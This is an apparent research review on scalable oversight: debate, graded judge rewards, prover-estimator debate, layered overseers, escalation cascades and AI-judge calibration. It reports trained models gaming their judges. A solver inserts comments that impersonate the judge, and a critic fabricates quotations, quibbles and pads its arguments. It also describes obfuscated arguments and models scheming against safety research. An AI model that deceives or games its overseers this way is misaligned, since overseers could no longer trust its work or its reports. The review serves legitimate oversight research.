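Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with ten little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but did not improve with consultancy. The verdicts people gave with high confidence after the debate were more reliable than the rest, which supports rewarding debaters more for them. But the percentages are consistent with a sample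 of 92 people, which would make the final accuracy uncertain by about 10 points either way and not clearly better than chance. At that accuracy, a debater defending the false claim would still win about 42% of the time.

Debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of similar judges discuss their verdicts. Judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, even when the judges with correct answers had been more confident beforehand. In diverse panels, the effect was reversed. Asking a panel for its confidence after a discussion could therefore give a less reliable number than asking each judge separately beforehand.

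### Training on the judge's probability

Arnesen and colleagues also trained debaters, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a version of DPO. For a given side of a debate, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers estimated how confident the judge would be in that side after each one. If these confidences are C₀ and C₁, the training target is

$$P(\text{speech 0 preferred}) = \sigma\big(\gamma\,(C_0 - C_1)\big)$$

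γ was 7 in the main runs. If one speech leaves the judge at 95% and the other at 55%, the target is 0.94. If the speeches leave the judge at 60% and 55%, the target is only 0.59. Ordinary DPO would use a hard label of 1 in both cases.

The researchers compared plain probabilities with hard labels and with two other ways of turning the judge's confidence into a reward, the logarithm of the probability and its log-odds. The logarithm gives more weight to increases from a low probability, so going from 5% to 10% adds as much reward as going from 50% to 100%. Log-odds give more weight to increases near certainty. Going from 95% to 99% adds 0.04 to the probability but 1.65 to the log-odds. After one round of training, the debaters trained on logarithms and log-odds beat the hard-label debater in 67% and 71% of debates, respectively. Against the debater trained on plain probabilities, they won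 41% and 42%.

All three graded rewards therefore produced better debaters than hard labels did. This is the closest comparison of the two kinds of reward, but it isn't quite a direct test. The hard labels recorded which speech left the judge more confident, not which debater won, so a speech that moved the judge from 55% to 60% could count as the better one. The researchers also compared the rewards by how many debates the models won, and a debater can win more often without making the judge more accurate.

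For the full training run, Arnesen and colleagues used plain probabilities and measured the judge's accuracy. It was 4 percentage points higher with the fully trained debaters than with the initial ones, but training consultants in the same way didn't improve it. The debaters learned to quote about twice as much of the story, while the consultants quoted 70% less and repeated themselves. The debaters' win rates with the trained judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under an untrained GPT-4o judge, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. Rewarding confidence thus seems to have encouraged models to present better evidence when they had an opponent, but to learn tricks specific to one judge when they had none.

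### Debate training with eight votes

The largest test so far appeared in August 2026. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that did not change during training. The same policy learned to write solutions as "Alice" and criticise them as "Bob". For each exchange, the researchers ran the judge eight times and rewarded Alice with the share of votes in her favour and Bob with the remaining share. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that trained directly on correctness.

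| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Verified answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on verified answers. The 2-point gain is modest and comes from pooling three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% chance that debate is better, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

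Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising after the peak while her accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the correct answers. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, such as remarks that the solution had passed inspection. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. With a critic, the reliability of the judge's verdicts stayed about the same for much longer, and Alice kept her peak accuracy. A developer who has no correct answers to check against can't tell when to stop training, so this stability matters more in practice than the extra 2 points.

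The runs without a critic used the same average of eight votes and still showed reward hacking, so a graded reward alone did not prevent it. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, and a trick that fools one run of the judge will probably fool the other seven.

Kenton and colleagues report no run that isolates the effect of averaging, for example by comparing it with a single vote or a majority verdict. The closest is a variant without a critic in which the judge compared two solutions and gave 1 to the better one and 0 to the other. Alice learned to exploit the judge faster in that variant than in the ordinary runs without a critic, but either the binary reward or the judge's reading two solutions instead of one could be the cause. The training algorithm is also proprietary, and if it rescales rewards within each group, as GRPO does, it may have discarded some of the information in the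 votes.

Graded rewards can encourage quibbling. Late in training, Bob often objected to trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These objections sometimes won him a few votes but seldom a majority. Averaging the votes rewarded this habit, whereas a majority rule would have discouraged it by giving it almost no reward. Alice's accuracy did not decline despite these objections. A developer could cap the reward so that raising the judge's confidence past 80% added nothing, much as Bai and colleagues clamped their soft labels. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Arnesen and colleagues tried this.

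### When the critic fools the judge

Debate can also replace one kind of hacking with another. In early experiments without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew long and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, using instructions and a penalty for going over. They think that without a restriction like this, debaters trained this way will probably learn to hack the judge by default. But the limit also stops Bob from explaining a subtle error properly.

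Telling Bob to be honest didn't help. His standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded because only votes against Alice earned him a reward. With a weaker version of the judge, which could not reason before answering and had to reply in under fifty words, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution and often fooled the judge. Letting Alice reply to the critique restored her accuracy almost to its level with the standard judge, but she also became more aggressive.

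In a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss, the proposer's accuracy increased, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking worsened. Kenton and colleagues note that the policy could already solve most of the mathematics problems in that experiment before training, and they suspect that this led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by limiting its reasoning. The two experiments differ in models, data and rules, so the word limit is only one possible reason for the different results.

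Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to classify solutions as right or wrong and another to convince the judge of the correct verdict. The first learned its task reasonably well, but the second improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too noisy or too hard to sway. A judge's low confidence in a true objection can therefore reflect the judge's limits more than the quality of the argument.

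Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined when a critic improves the labels that a weak judge would supply for training. They tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic problems, without training any of them. The critic was free to agree with the proposer. Adding a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no measurable difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

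The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the two pairs where it didn't help, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked the solutions less often once a critic had spoken. With only five pairs, this explanation is a hypothesis. In the three successful pairs, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. This is useful for training because accepting a wrong answer teaches the policy to repeat it. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

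### Obfuscated arguments

A critic can help only if it can find the flaw. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest debater gives an argument so long and complex that its error is impossible to locate. Suppose exactly one of an argument's 100 steps is wrong and neither debater can tell which, though both may know that the conclusion is false. A critic that has to name the faulty step and picks at random will fail 99 times in 100.

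A judge who can't distinguish this argument from a sound one of the same length is right to be unsure. Rewarding debaters by the judge's probability then favours the dishonest debater. If the judge settles at 50%, the argument gets a reward of 0.5, whereas a simple lie that the critic could refute would get close to 0. A cutoff doesn't solve this either, because whatever tips the judge slightly to one side then decides the whole reward.

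Making debaters write out every step in a form that a human can check would, in principle, expose the flaw. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the human-checkable argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own argument is short. Debates therefore usually break a claim into smaller claims and examine only one of them at each stage, so an error in the others can go unnoticed.

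### Probabilities as moves in the game

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the second player's task. The *prover* still breaks a claim into subclaims, but the *estimator* only has to give each subclaim a probability of being true, rather than find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

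In the 100-step example, the estimator can give every step a probability of 99%. Those probabilities are accurate given what either player knows, so the prover can't identify a step where the estimator is wrong. The estimator wins if neither player can find a flaw in the probabilities. The player who made the obscure argument, rather than the honest critic, now has to find a specific error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator, with little more computation than the prover uses, can always find probabilities that the prover can't tell from the truth. An honest estimator can therefore win on average against a dishonest prover. An honest prover can also win against any estimator if it can break its claim into subclaims that are solvable and *stable*.

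Stability means that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not greatly affect the truth of the original claim. These probabilities are *marginal*, meaning that each one concerns a single subclaim by itself. The first version of the paper used conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem that the July 2026 revision corrected.

A simplified example shows why this condition is needed. Suppose a conclusion depends on all 100 subclaims being true, and each is 99% likely. If the subclaims are all true or all false together, the conclusion is 99% likely. But if exactly one is always false, and it could equally be any of them, the conclusion is certainly false, as in the obfuscated argument. Now suppose the conclusion needs only 60 of the 100 subclaims. On average one subclaim is false, so the chance that 41 or more are false is at most 1 in 41, however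 the errors are related. The conclusion is therefore at least 97% likely, despite the small doubt about each subclaim.

However, the protocol also rejects some correct arguments. A long chain of reasoning in which every link matters may be sound and still fail the condition. The prover needs only one stable way to make its case, such as a set of software tests that together give good evidence even if no single test is conclusive. If it has none, an honest estimator can defeat a true claim, but dishonest provers still don't benefit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety.

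The estimator's incentives also differ from those of a debater whose reward is the judge's confidence. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained the estimator with the *Brier score*, which penalises a probability p by (y − p)², where y is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. If a subclaim is 60% likely to be true, the average penalty is 0.24 for answering 60% and 0.36 for answering 95%. The estimator therefore does best by being as sure as the evidence allows, whereas a debater rewarded by the judge's probability always gains from making the judge more certain in its favour.

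Guan and Hou found that none of this worked with small Llama models. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without clearly improving. In one sample debate, it gave probabilities near 50% throughout, although it had the relevant text. The prover often produced subclaims that had little to do with the original claim. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better than the main 1-billion-parameter version.

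Guan and Hou interpret this as a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, rather than merely a matter of scale. The experiment doesn't support that strong a conclusion. The prover's KL divergence from its starting point stayed almost flat, so it had hardly learned anything, and the debates were too shallow for obfuscation to arise. The result is better evidence that small models can't yet play the game. Guan and Hou recommend training the estimator until its probabilities are calibrated before letting a prover compete against it.

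## What should happen to doubt when overseers are layered?

Like the prover–estimator game, two older proposals divide the judging, so that helpers check the parts of a task and a person then judges the whole. A mistake or doubt about one part can affect the final verdict without the final overseer knowing about it.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed *recursive reward modeling* for tasks that people can't judge unaided. A person first trains a helper on a simpler task, using ordinary feedback. The helper then helps the person judge a more capable model on a harder task, that model helps judge the next one, and so on. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, helpers could summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose. The plan assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it. If the person forgets to have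 some aspect of the novel checked, training may push that aspect in any direction. Leike and colleagues left open whether a helper's mistakes lead to larger ones in the next model or whether training could reduce them.

In *iterated amplification*, a person instead splits a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a better helper in the next round. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. But these problems have exact answers and the program always split them correctly, so the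 experiments don't show how doubt about a subanswer would spread.

### What five approvals are worth

Suppose a model writes advice about a rental contract, and five helpers each check one part: the deposit, the notice period, repairs, rent increases or subletting. Each approved part has a 90% chance of being sound, independently of the others, and the advice is good only if all five parts are sound. If the helpers approve every part, the chance that the advice is good is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The final overseer sees five approvals and may well report 95% confidence that the advice is good.

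Because this doubt is lost, the 2p − 1 rule gives the advice a weight of 0.90 when it should be 0.18, and a soft label lets the reward gap grow to 2.94 when it should stop at 0.37. More layers make the problem worse. If each of the five approvals itself depended on five checks of this quality, the chance that everything was sound would be 7%. With a single layer, 95% confidence would require each helper's approval to be right 99% of the time.

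Five approvals mean something quite different if all five helpers checked the same point. The table compares the two cases and shows the effect of shared errors. In every case, each helper is right 90% of the time. The second column assumes that the point was as likely to be right as wrong before the checks, and that helpers are as likely to approve a wrong point as to reject a right one.

| How the errors are related | Five different parts, all sound | Five checks of one point, all agreeing and right |
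|---|---|---|
| Independent | 59% | over 99.99% |
| A shared flaw misleads all five in 5% of cases | 72% | 94% |
| All five always err together | 90% | 90% |

Shared errors make the first kind of approval more reliable and the second kind less so. A figure of 95% is too high for five different parts, however the errors are related, because the whole can't be more likely sound than any one part. Giving the final overseer each helper's probability would therefore help, but the overseer also needs to know how the parts fit together and how often the helpers fail together.

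Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that existing oversight methods don't handle such correlations well. They worry about AI systems that do safety research on their successors. In their example, ten papers each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal), but all ten may rest on the same unproven assumption.

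As an invented example, suppose the next model has a 50% chance of scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if it isn't. If the results are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the papers' shared assumption is false, in which case the results would be equally likely whether or not the model is scheming, the chance falls only to about 9%. Treating the results as independent could therefore make the combined assessment far too confident, even if each paper is correct given its assumptions.

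Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to be more correlated than human research, because the models share weights, training data and training methods. Some correlations may be hard to find, since groups of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them do.

### What experiments have measured

Much of the evidence on assisted judging covers a single layer. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people an unreliable chatbot and asked them to find answers they could justifiably be confident in. One task used specialised exam questions, and the other used questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question. People with the chatbot beat the chatbot alone by about 10 percentage points, and beat their own unaided accuracy by up to 36 points.

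These results come from eight people, four per task, who each answered 100 questions. The researchers excluded one other participant from each task who did better unaided than the model, because the experiment was meant to imitate overseers who know less than the model. The improvement is encouraging for label quality. But for confidence weighting to work, people would also have to be less sure of the answers they still got wrong, and an articulate assistant could make them surer of all their answers, right or wrong.

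With several layers, the capability gap between overseer and model at each step also matters. Engels and colleagues studied in 2025 how this gap affects the chance of successful oversight, as Overman and Bayati (2026) note in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Adding layers makes each gap smaller, but then every layer has to succeed. If one large step would work half the time, three smaller, independent steps are better only if each works more than 79% of the time.

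Extra layers also face a theoretical limit. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that when every judge in a stack sees only the same text, later judges have no finer information than earlier ones about whether the text is fabricated. Confidence scores based on that text don't change this. The limit doesn't apply if the layers pass up something more, such as a record of the sources a helper retrieved. In the rental example, the helper who checked the notice period should pass up the statute it found along with its 90% confidence.

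No one seems to have directly tested passing doubt between layers. A direct test would involve training a policy twice under the same layered overseer, once with plain approvals passed upwards and once with probabilities, and comparing the two policies on tasks with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues list developing and testing methods for correlated uncertainty as future work. Until someone runs such a test, the case for passing doubt upwards rests mainly on the arithmetic.

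### Sending doubtful cases to a better judge

Researchers have tested a simpler approach, in which one layer's doubt determines whether the next layer reviews a case at all. If a developer only weakens the update, the policy learns little from a doubtful case. Sending the case to the next layer takes more resources but can replace the verdict with a better one.

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model that compares two answers and estimates how far the pair is from its training data. When that distance was large, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, judged the pair instead. The researchers ignored doubt that comes from differences in taste because escalation can't settle it. The table compares this method's accuracy on two tests of reward models with the accuracy from sending the same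 number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1.

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | RewardBench, most uncertain | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, most uncertain | RM-Bench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| About 10% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| About 25% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| About 43% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

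On RewardBench, sending 43% of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 brought 86% of the possible improvement. This took 55% of the time needed to judge every pair this way, rather than 43%, because uncertain pairs take longer to judge.

The benefit was much smaller once Xu and colleagues trained policies. With no escalation, the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard was 28.1%. Escalating the most uncertain 18% of comparisons raised it to 29.8%, and escalating about as many at random gave 28.5%. Differences this small could be due to chance, but escalating by uncertainty beat escalating at random at all three escalation rates on this test, which makes chance less likely.

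The design also ignores doubt at the second layer, because it treated DeepSeek-R1's pick as almost certain unless DeepSeek-R1 called a tie. If "almost certain" meant 99%, each pick would set a reward gap of 4.6. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time, which would justify a gap of only 1.3. The pairs that the reward model was least sure about could therefore have produced some of the strongest updates. A developer could avoid this by escalating the case but weighting the new verdict by the second judge's own confidence.

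### What a cascade costs

A *cascade* accepts a cheap judge's confident verdicts and sends the rest to an expensive one. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested one in September. JEV is a commercial model that returns a probability for each allowed verdict and writes no text. It costs about $0.04 per 1,000 judgments, and GPT-6 Astra costs about $12. JEV judged each pair in both orders, and GPT-6 judged the pair if JEV's average confidence was below a threshold. The threshold was 90% for the first two rows below and stricter for the third, a live test on new and harder material.

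| Test pairs | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | Cascade | Escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |
| New material (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

On RewardBench, the cascade beat both judges because they made different mistakes, and JEV's were mostly in verdicts it was unsure about. The cascade saved much less on the harder sets because JEV was rightly unsure more often. Using the cascade gives a better result than weakening the doubtful updates could. With JEV alone, a developer would have to train weakly on most of the JudgeBench pairs, while the cascade supplies verdicts that are right about 92% of the time. Li and colleagues didn't train a policy, so it is unknown how much the better verdicts would improve one.

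The threshold has to be set using local examples. In simulations, Li and colleagues looked for the cheapest threshold that lowered accuracy by at most two points on a labelled sample. When they chose it from the measured accuracy loss alone, the loss on the remaining data exceeded that limit in 40–50% of trials. Requiring the pessimistic end of the loss's confidence interval to stay within the limit reduced this to about 5% with roughly 100 labels.

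*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), a study of legal cases, gives a rule for when the costs are known. Its system sends uncertain cases from a cheap model to a language model, and those that remain uncertain to a person. It accepts a verdict when

$$\text{confidence} > 1 - \frac{\text{cost of review}}{\text{cost of an error}}$$

If avoiding one error is worth ten reviews, verdicts held with more than 90% confidence stand without review. That threshold is right only if the reviewer never makes mistakes. If the reviewer would get a fraction e of the escalated cases wrong, the threshold falls by e, so a 10% error rate lowers it to 80%.

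That error rate is easy to underestimate, because judges tend to get the same cases wrong. GPT-6 was wrong on 7% of all JudgeBench pairs but on 20% of those that JEV got wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a much stronger overlap when they compared JEV with three inexpensive language models on written criteria. On JEV's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated the mistake, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, cascades that started with JEV beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. Using each company's more expensive model as the second judge didn't help more. Escalation among similar models thus mainly saves money, and a developer who wants better verdicts needs a second judge that makes mistakes on different cases.

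Escalation also misses errors that the first judge makes confidently. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), one AI overseer reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. No threshold could separate those two groups usefully. Another overseer's confidence was 15.7 points lower in its wrong rejections, so a threshold could catch some of them.

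### When the overseer is weaker than the model

If the model in training is more capable than every available overseer, there may be nobody better to ask. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imitated this situation with two language models. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the difference between the small model and a large one trained on correct answers the student had made up:

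$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 84%, the student has recovered 80% of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, the supervisor's labels were soft, so its doubt was already part of the training target. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, ordinary training recovered a median of about 25% of the gap. An added loss that reinforced the student's own answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor, raised this to nearly 80%. In the notation of *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), f is the student's probability that a statement is true, f_w is the supervisor's, and f̂ is the student's probability rounded to 0 or 1. If α is the share of the loss given to the student's own answer, the combined loss is

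$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

CE is cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting a label. The combined loss has the same effect as a soft label of (1 − α)f_w + αf̂. For example, if the supervisor gives a statement a 10% chance of being true and the student gives it 80%, ordinary training pulls the student down to 10%. With α at 0.5 and the student's answer rounded to 100%, the target is 55%, so the student becomes less sure but keeps its answer.

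The supervisor's confidence still has some influence, since a supervisor at 40% would give a target of 70%. But the method relies mostly on the student, whereas CW-PO relied on the small rater's confidence. Rounding also removes the student's doubt. With a 50% cutoff, a student at 51% gets the same target as one at 99%.

The arithmetic is the same when the student is wrong. If the statement is false, the supervisor's 10% was a good label and ordinary training would have corrected the student, but the added loss keeps the student at 55%. The method therefore depends on the student being right in most disagreements, which a developer without correct answers can't check. If a model had learned to prefer flattering answers, for instance, the loss would help preserve that preference even when an overseer objected.

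Burns and colleagues found signs of this limit. The confidence loss helped little or hurt performance on some tasks, including those where the student was only slightly stronger than the supervisor and those where larger models eventually do worse even with correct labels. The most relevant task was predicting the human preferences used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Ordinary training usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on that task, and the best method they found was extra training on unlabelled text, not the confidence loss.

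They also tried a ladder of models on chess puzzles, where each model labelled moves for a slightly larger one. This recovered more of the gap than having the smallest model teach the largest directly. Each model passed on only its top move, without a probability, so layers can help even when uncertainty isn't passed between them. We don't know whether passing on the probabilities would have helped more.

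Later work makes more use of the supervisor's confidence. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) found that students did consistently better when ordinary cross-entropy was combined with *reverse cross-entropy*, which swaps the roles of student and supervisor in the loss. For yes-or-no labels, the reverse loss pushes on the student's log-odds with a force of

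$$f(1-f)\,\log\frac{f_w}{1-f_w}$$

The logarithm is the same log-odds weight as in the voting rule. When the student's prediction is 50%, a 90% label pushes it with a force of 0.55, a 60% label with a force of 0.10, and a 50% label not at all. The same paper found that the student gains more when its predictions are more decisive, which fits the success of the added loss.

*Trust Functions* (2026) goes further by learning which of the supervisor's labels to trust, and reports nearly lossless results. It also cites earlier evidence that confidently wrong labels can destabilise the student when the new data differ from what the supervisor was trained on. Weighting by the supervisor's stated confidence would make those labels count the most.

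Some confident mistakes can still be useful if the developer knows what the overseer believed. In an early experiment, people watching a video rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting such feedback to the behaviour the person thought they saw. The approval then becomes evidence that grasping the ball is good, and no longer rewards placing the hand in front of it. Giving the approval a low weight would have lost good information, because the person was sure and was right about what they wanted. The proposal is theoretical so far, and it requires a model of people's beliefs accurate enough to show when they have misread what happened.

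## How well do overseers know when they are wrong?

Weights, soft labels, cutoffs and escalation all work only if the overseer is less sure of the verdicts it gets wrong than of those it gets right. Human judges of debates were fairly well calibrated, but people who work with a persuasive chatbot may be overconfident. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) criticizes researchers for usually assuming that AI judges are calibrated without checking.

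### Three measures on ten verdicts

Suppose three judges give the same ten verdicts. Five are about arithmetic, and four of those are right. The other five are about tenancy law, and three of those are right. The judges differ only in how sure they are.

| Judge | Confidence on arithmetic (4 of 5 right) | Confidence on tenancy (3 of 5 right) | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
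| A | 80% | 60% | 0 | 0.200 | 0.62 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| C | 99% | 90% | 0.245 | 0.263 | 0.62 |

*Expected calibration error* groups verdicts by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. Judge C is off by 19 points on arithmetic and 30 on tenancy, an average of 24.5 points. The Brier score, which Guan and Hou used to train their estimator, averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better on both measures.

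The ranking score, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Judge A's verdicts form 21 such pairs, of which 8 are in the right order, 10 are tied and 3 are reversed, so the score is 13/21, or about 0.62.

Judge B has no calibration error, yet its confidence is useless for choosing which verdicts to trust. Judge C is badly overconfident but ranks its verdicts as well as judge A does, so a developer who drops the less confident half would drop the same five with either A or C. Relative weights also depend mainly on ranking, because the developer can assign them by rank, for example 3 to the more confident half and 1 to the rest. If the weights are all too high or too low, Adam cancels most of the error.

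Soft labels need the probabilities themselves to be right. Judge C's 90% would let the reward gap on a tenancy pair grow to 2.20, when it should stop at 0.41. Pessimistic rewards have a similar problem. If an ensemble's spread is half what it should be, a deduction based on variance is a quarter of the right size. Hahami and colleagues suggest that developers who tune the deduction by hand may be unknowingly correcting for such errors, and that calibration becomes essential once a formula sets the size of the deduction.

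### How overconfident AI judges are

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 AI judges on the 350 pairs in JudgeBench, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one. When the judges stated their confidence as a percentage, the calibration error was about 12 points for DeepSeek-R1, 26 for GPT-4.1, 39 for GPT-4o and 74 for Mistral-Nemo. These figures may be too high, because the scoring was probably stricter than a simple choice between two answers. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy was 20%, when guessing would give 50%, and GPT-4.1 scored 63%, compared with 72% on JudgeBench in Li and colleagues' work on the JEV cascade.

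The newest judges do much better on questions with a checkable answer. Li and colleagues found that when GPT-6 Astra was at least 90% confident on JudgeBench, it was wrong only 2.0% of the time, compared with 6.5% for JEV. Their ranking scores were 0.91 and 0.75. But a judge can still be confident in a large share of its mistakes. JEV was at least 90% confident in 12% of its errors, GPT-6 Astra in 25%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 68%, so a cutoff at 90% confidence would miss most of Gemini's errors.

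In another test, confidence was less informative when the worse answer was more elaborately written. When JEV was at least 90% confident, it was wrong on 1.5% of pairs where the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9% of pairs where the worse answer was.

The judges' confidence failed completely as a guide to accuracy when they had to check long answers for false statements without any reference text. JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 agreed with human labels only 54–56% of the time, but their average confidence was 91–96%. The 2c − 1 rule would give these verdicts average weights of 0.82 to 0.92, when their accuracy justifies only about 0.1. Relative weights would not have helped either, because JEV's ranking score was 0.498, about the same as chance. Much of the feedback that developers want from AI judges is on open-ended writing like this.

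A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to its calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Calibration generally improved with model size and more reasoning, but newer models weren't always better calibrated.

### Percentages, votes and token probabilities

*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several sources of confidence on two small judges. The table gives the expected calibration error.

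| Source of confidence | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, no reasoning | 0.118 | 0.185 |
| Stated percentage after reasoning | 0.087 | 0.169 |
| Share of 10 votes | 0.140 | 0.217 |
| Share of 30 votes | 0.137 | 0.208 |
| Token probabilities | 0.129 | 0.210 |
| Token probabilities, rescaled | 0.083 | 0.153 |
| Stated percentage after training for calibration | 0.088 | 0.102 |

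Tripling the number of votes hardly helped, probably because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. Stated percentages did best without correction, and asking for reasoning first improved them. Reasoning therefore seems to affect stated percentages differently from token probabilities, which it pushed to extremes in *Constitutional AI*.

For the last row, the researchers trained each judge with reinforcement learning on 50,000 single verdicts, with a reward of 1 minus the Brier penalty. The training also raised the judges' agreement with the majority verdict, from 78% to 87% for Gemma and from 67% to 86% for Qwen. But the verdicts came from Gemini-2.5-Flash playing randomly chosen personas, so the judges learned to predict how often those personas would prefer an answer, which may differ from how often real people would.

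Tian and colleagues report all three sources for eight judges, and stated percentages also had the lowest error for six of them. With GPT-4.1, the error was 26 points for stated percentages, 35 for ten votes and 34 for token probabilities. DeepSeek-R1 was an exception, with errors of 12, 7 and 7 points in the same order. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge rated 490 pairs, and its stated probabilities were off by 12 points on average, compared with 27 for token probabilities. But when the judge gave the first answer about a 69% chance of being better, that answer was better only 46% of the time.

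These results don't show which source is best in general. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which source ranks best can change with how researchers measure calibration, even when the answers are the same. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that stated percentages are also coarse, mostly multiples of five between 80% and 100%, and *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that the wording of the request affects their calibration. A developer therefore has to test the exact judge and prompt that will supply the training labels.

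### What an ensemble's spread predicts

Reward models give two kinds of uncertainty, one much better than the other. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles of reward models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The ensemble's average prediction of how likely a person was to prefer one summary was well calibrated, and it stayed reasonably so on summaries of news articles, which the models had not seen in training.

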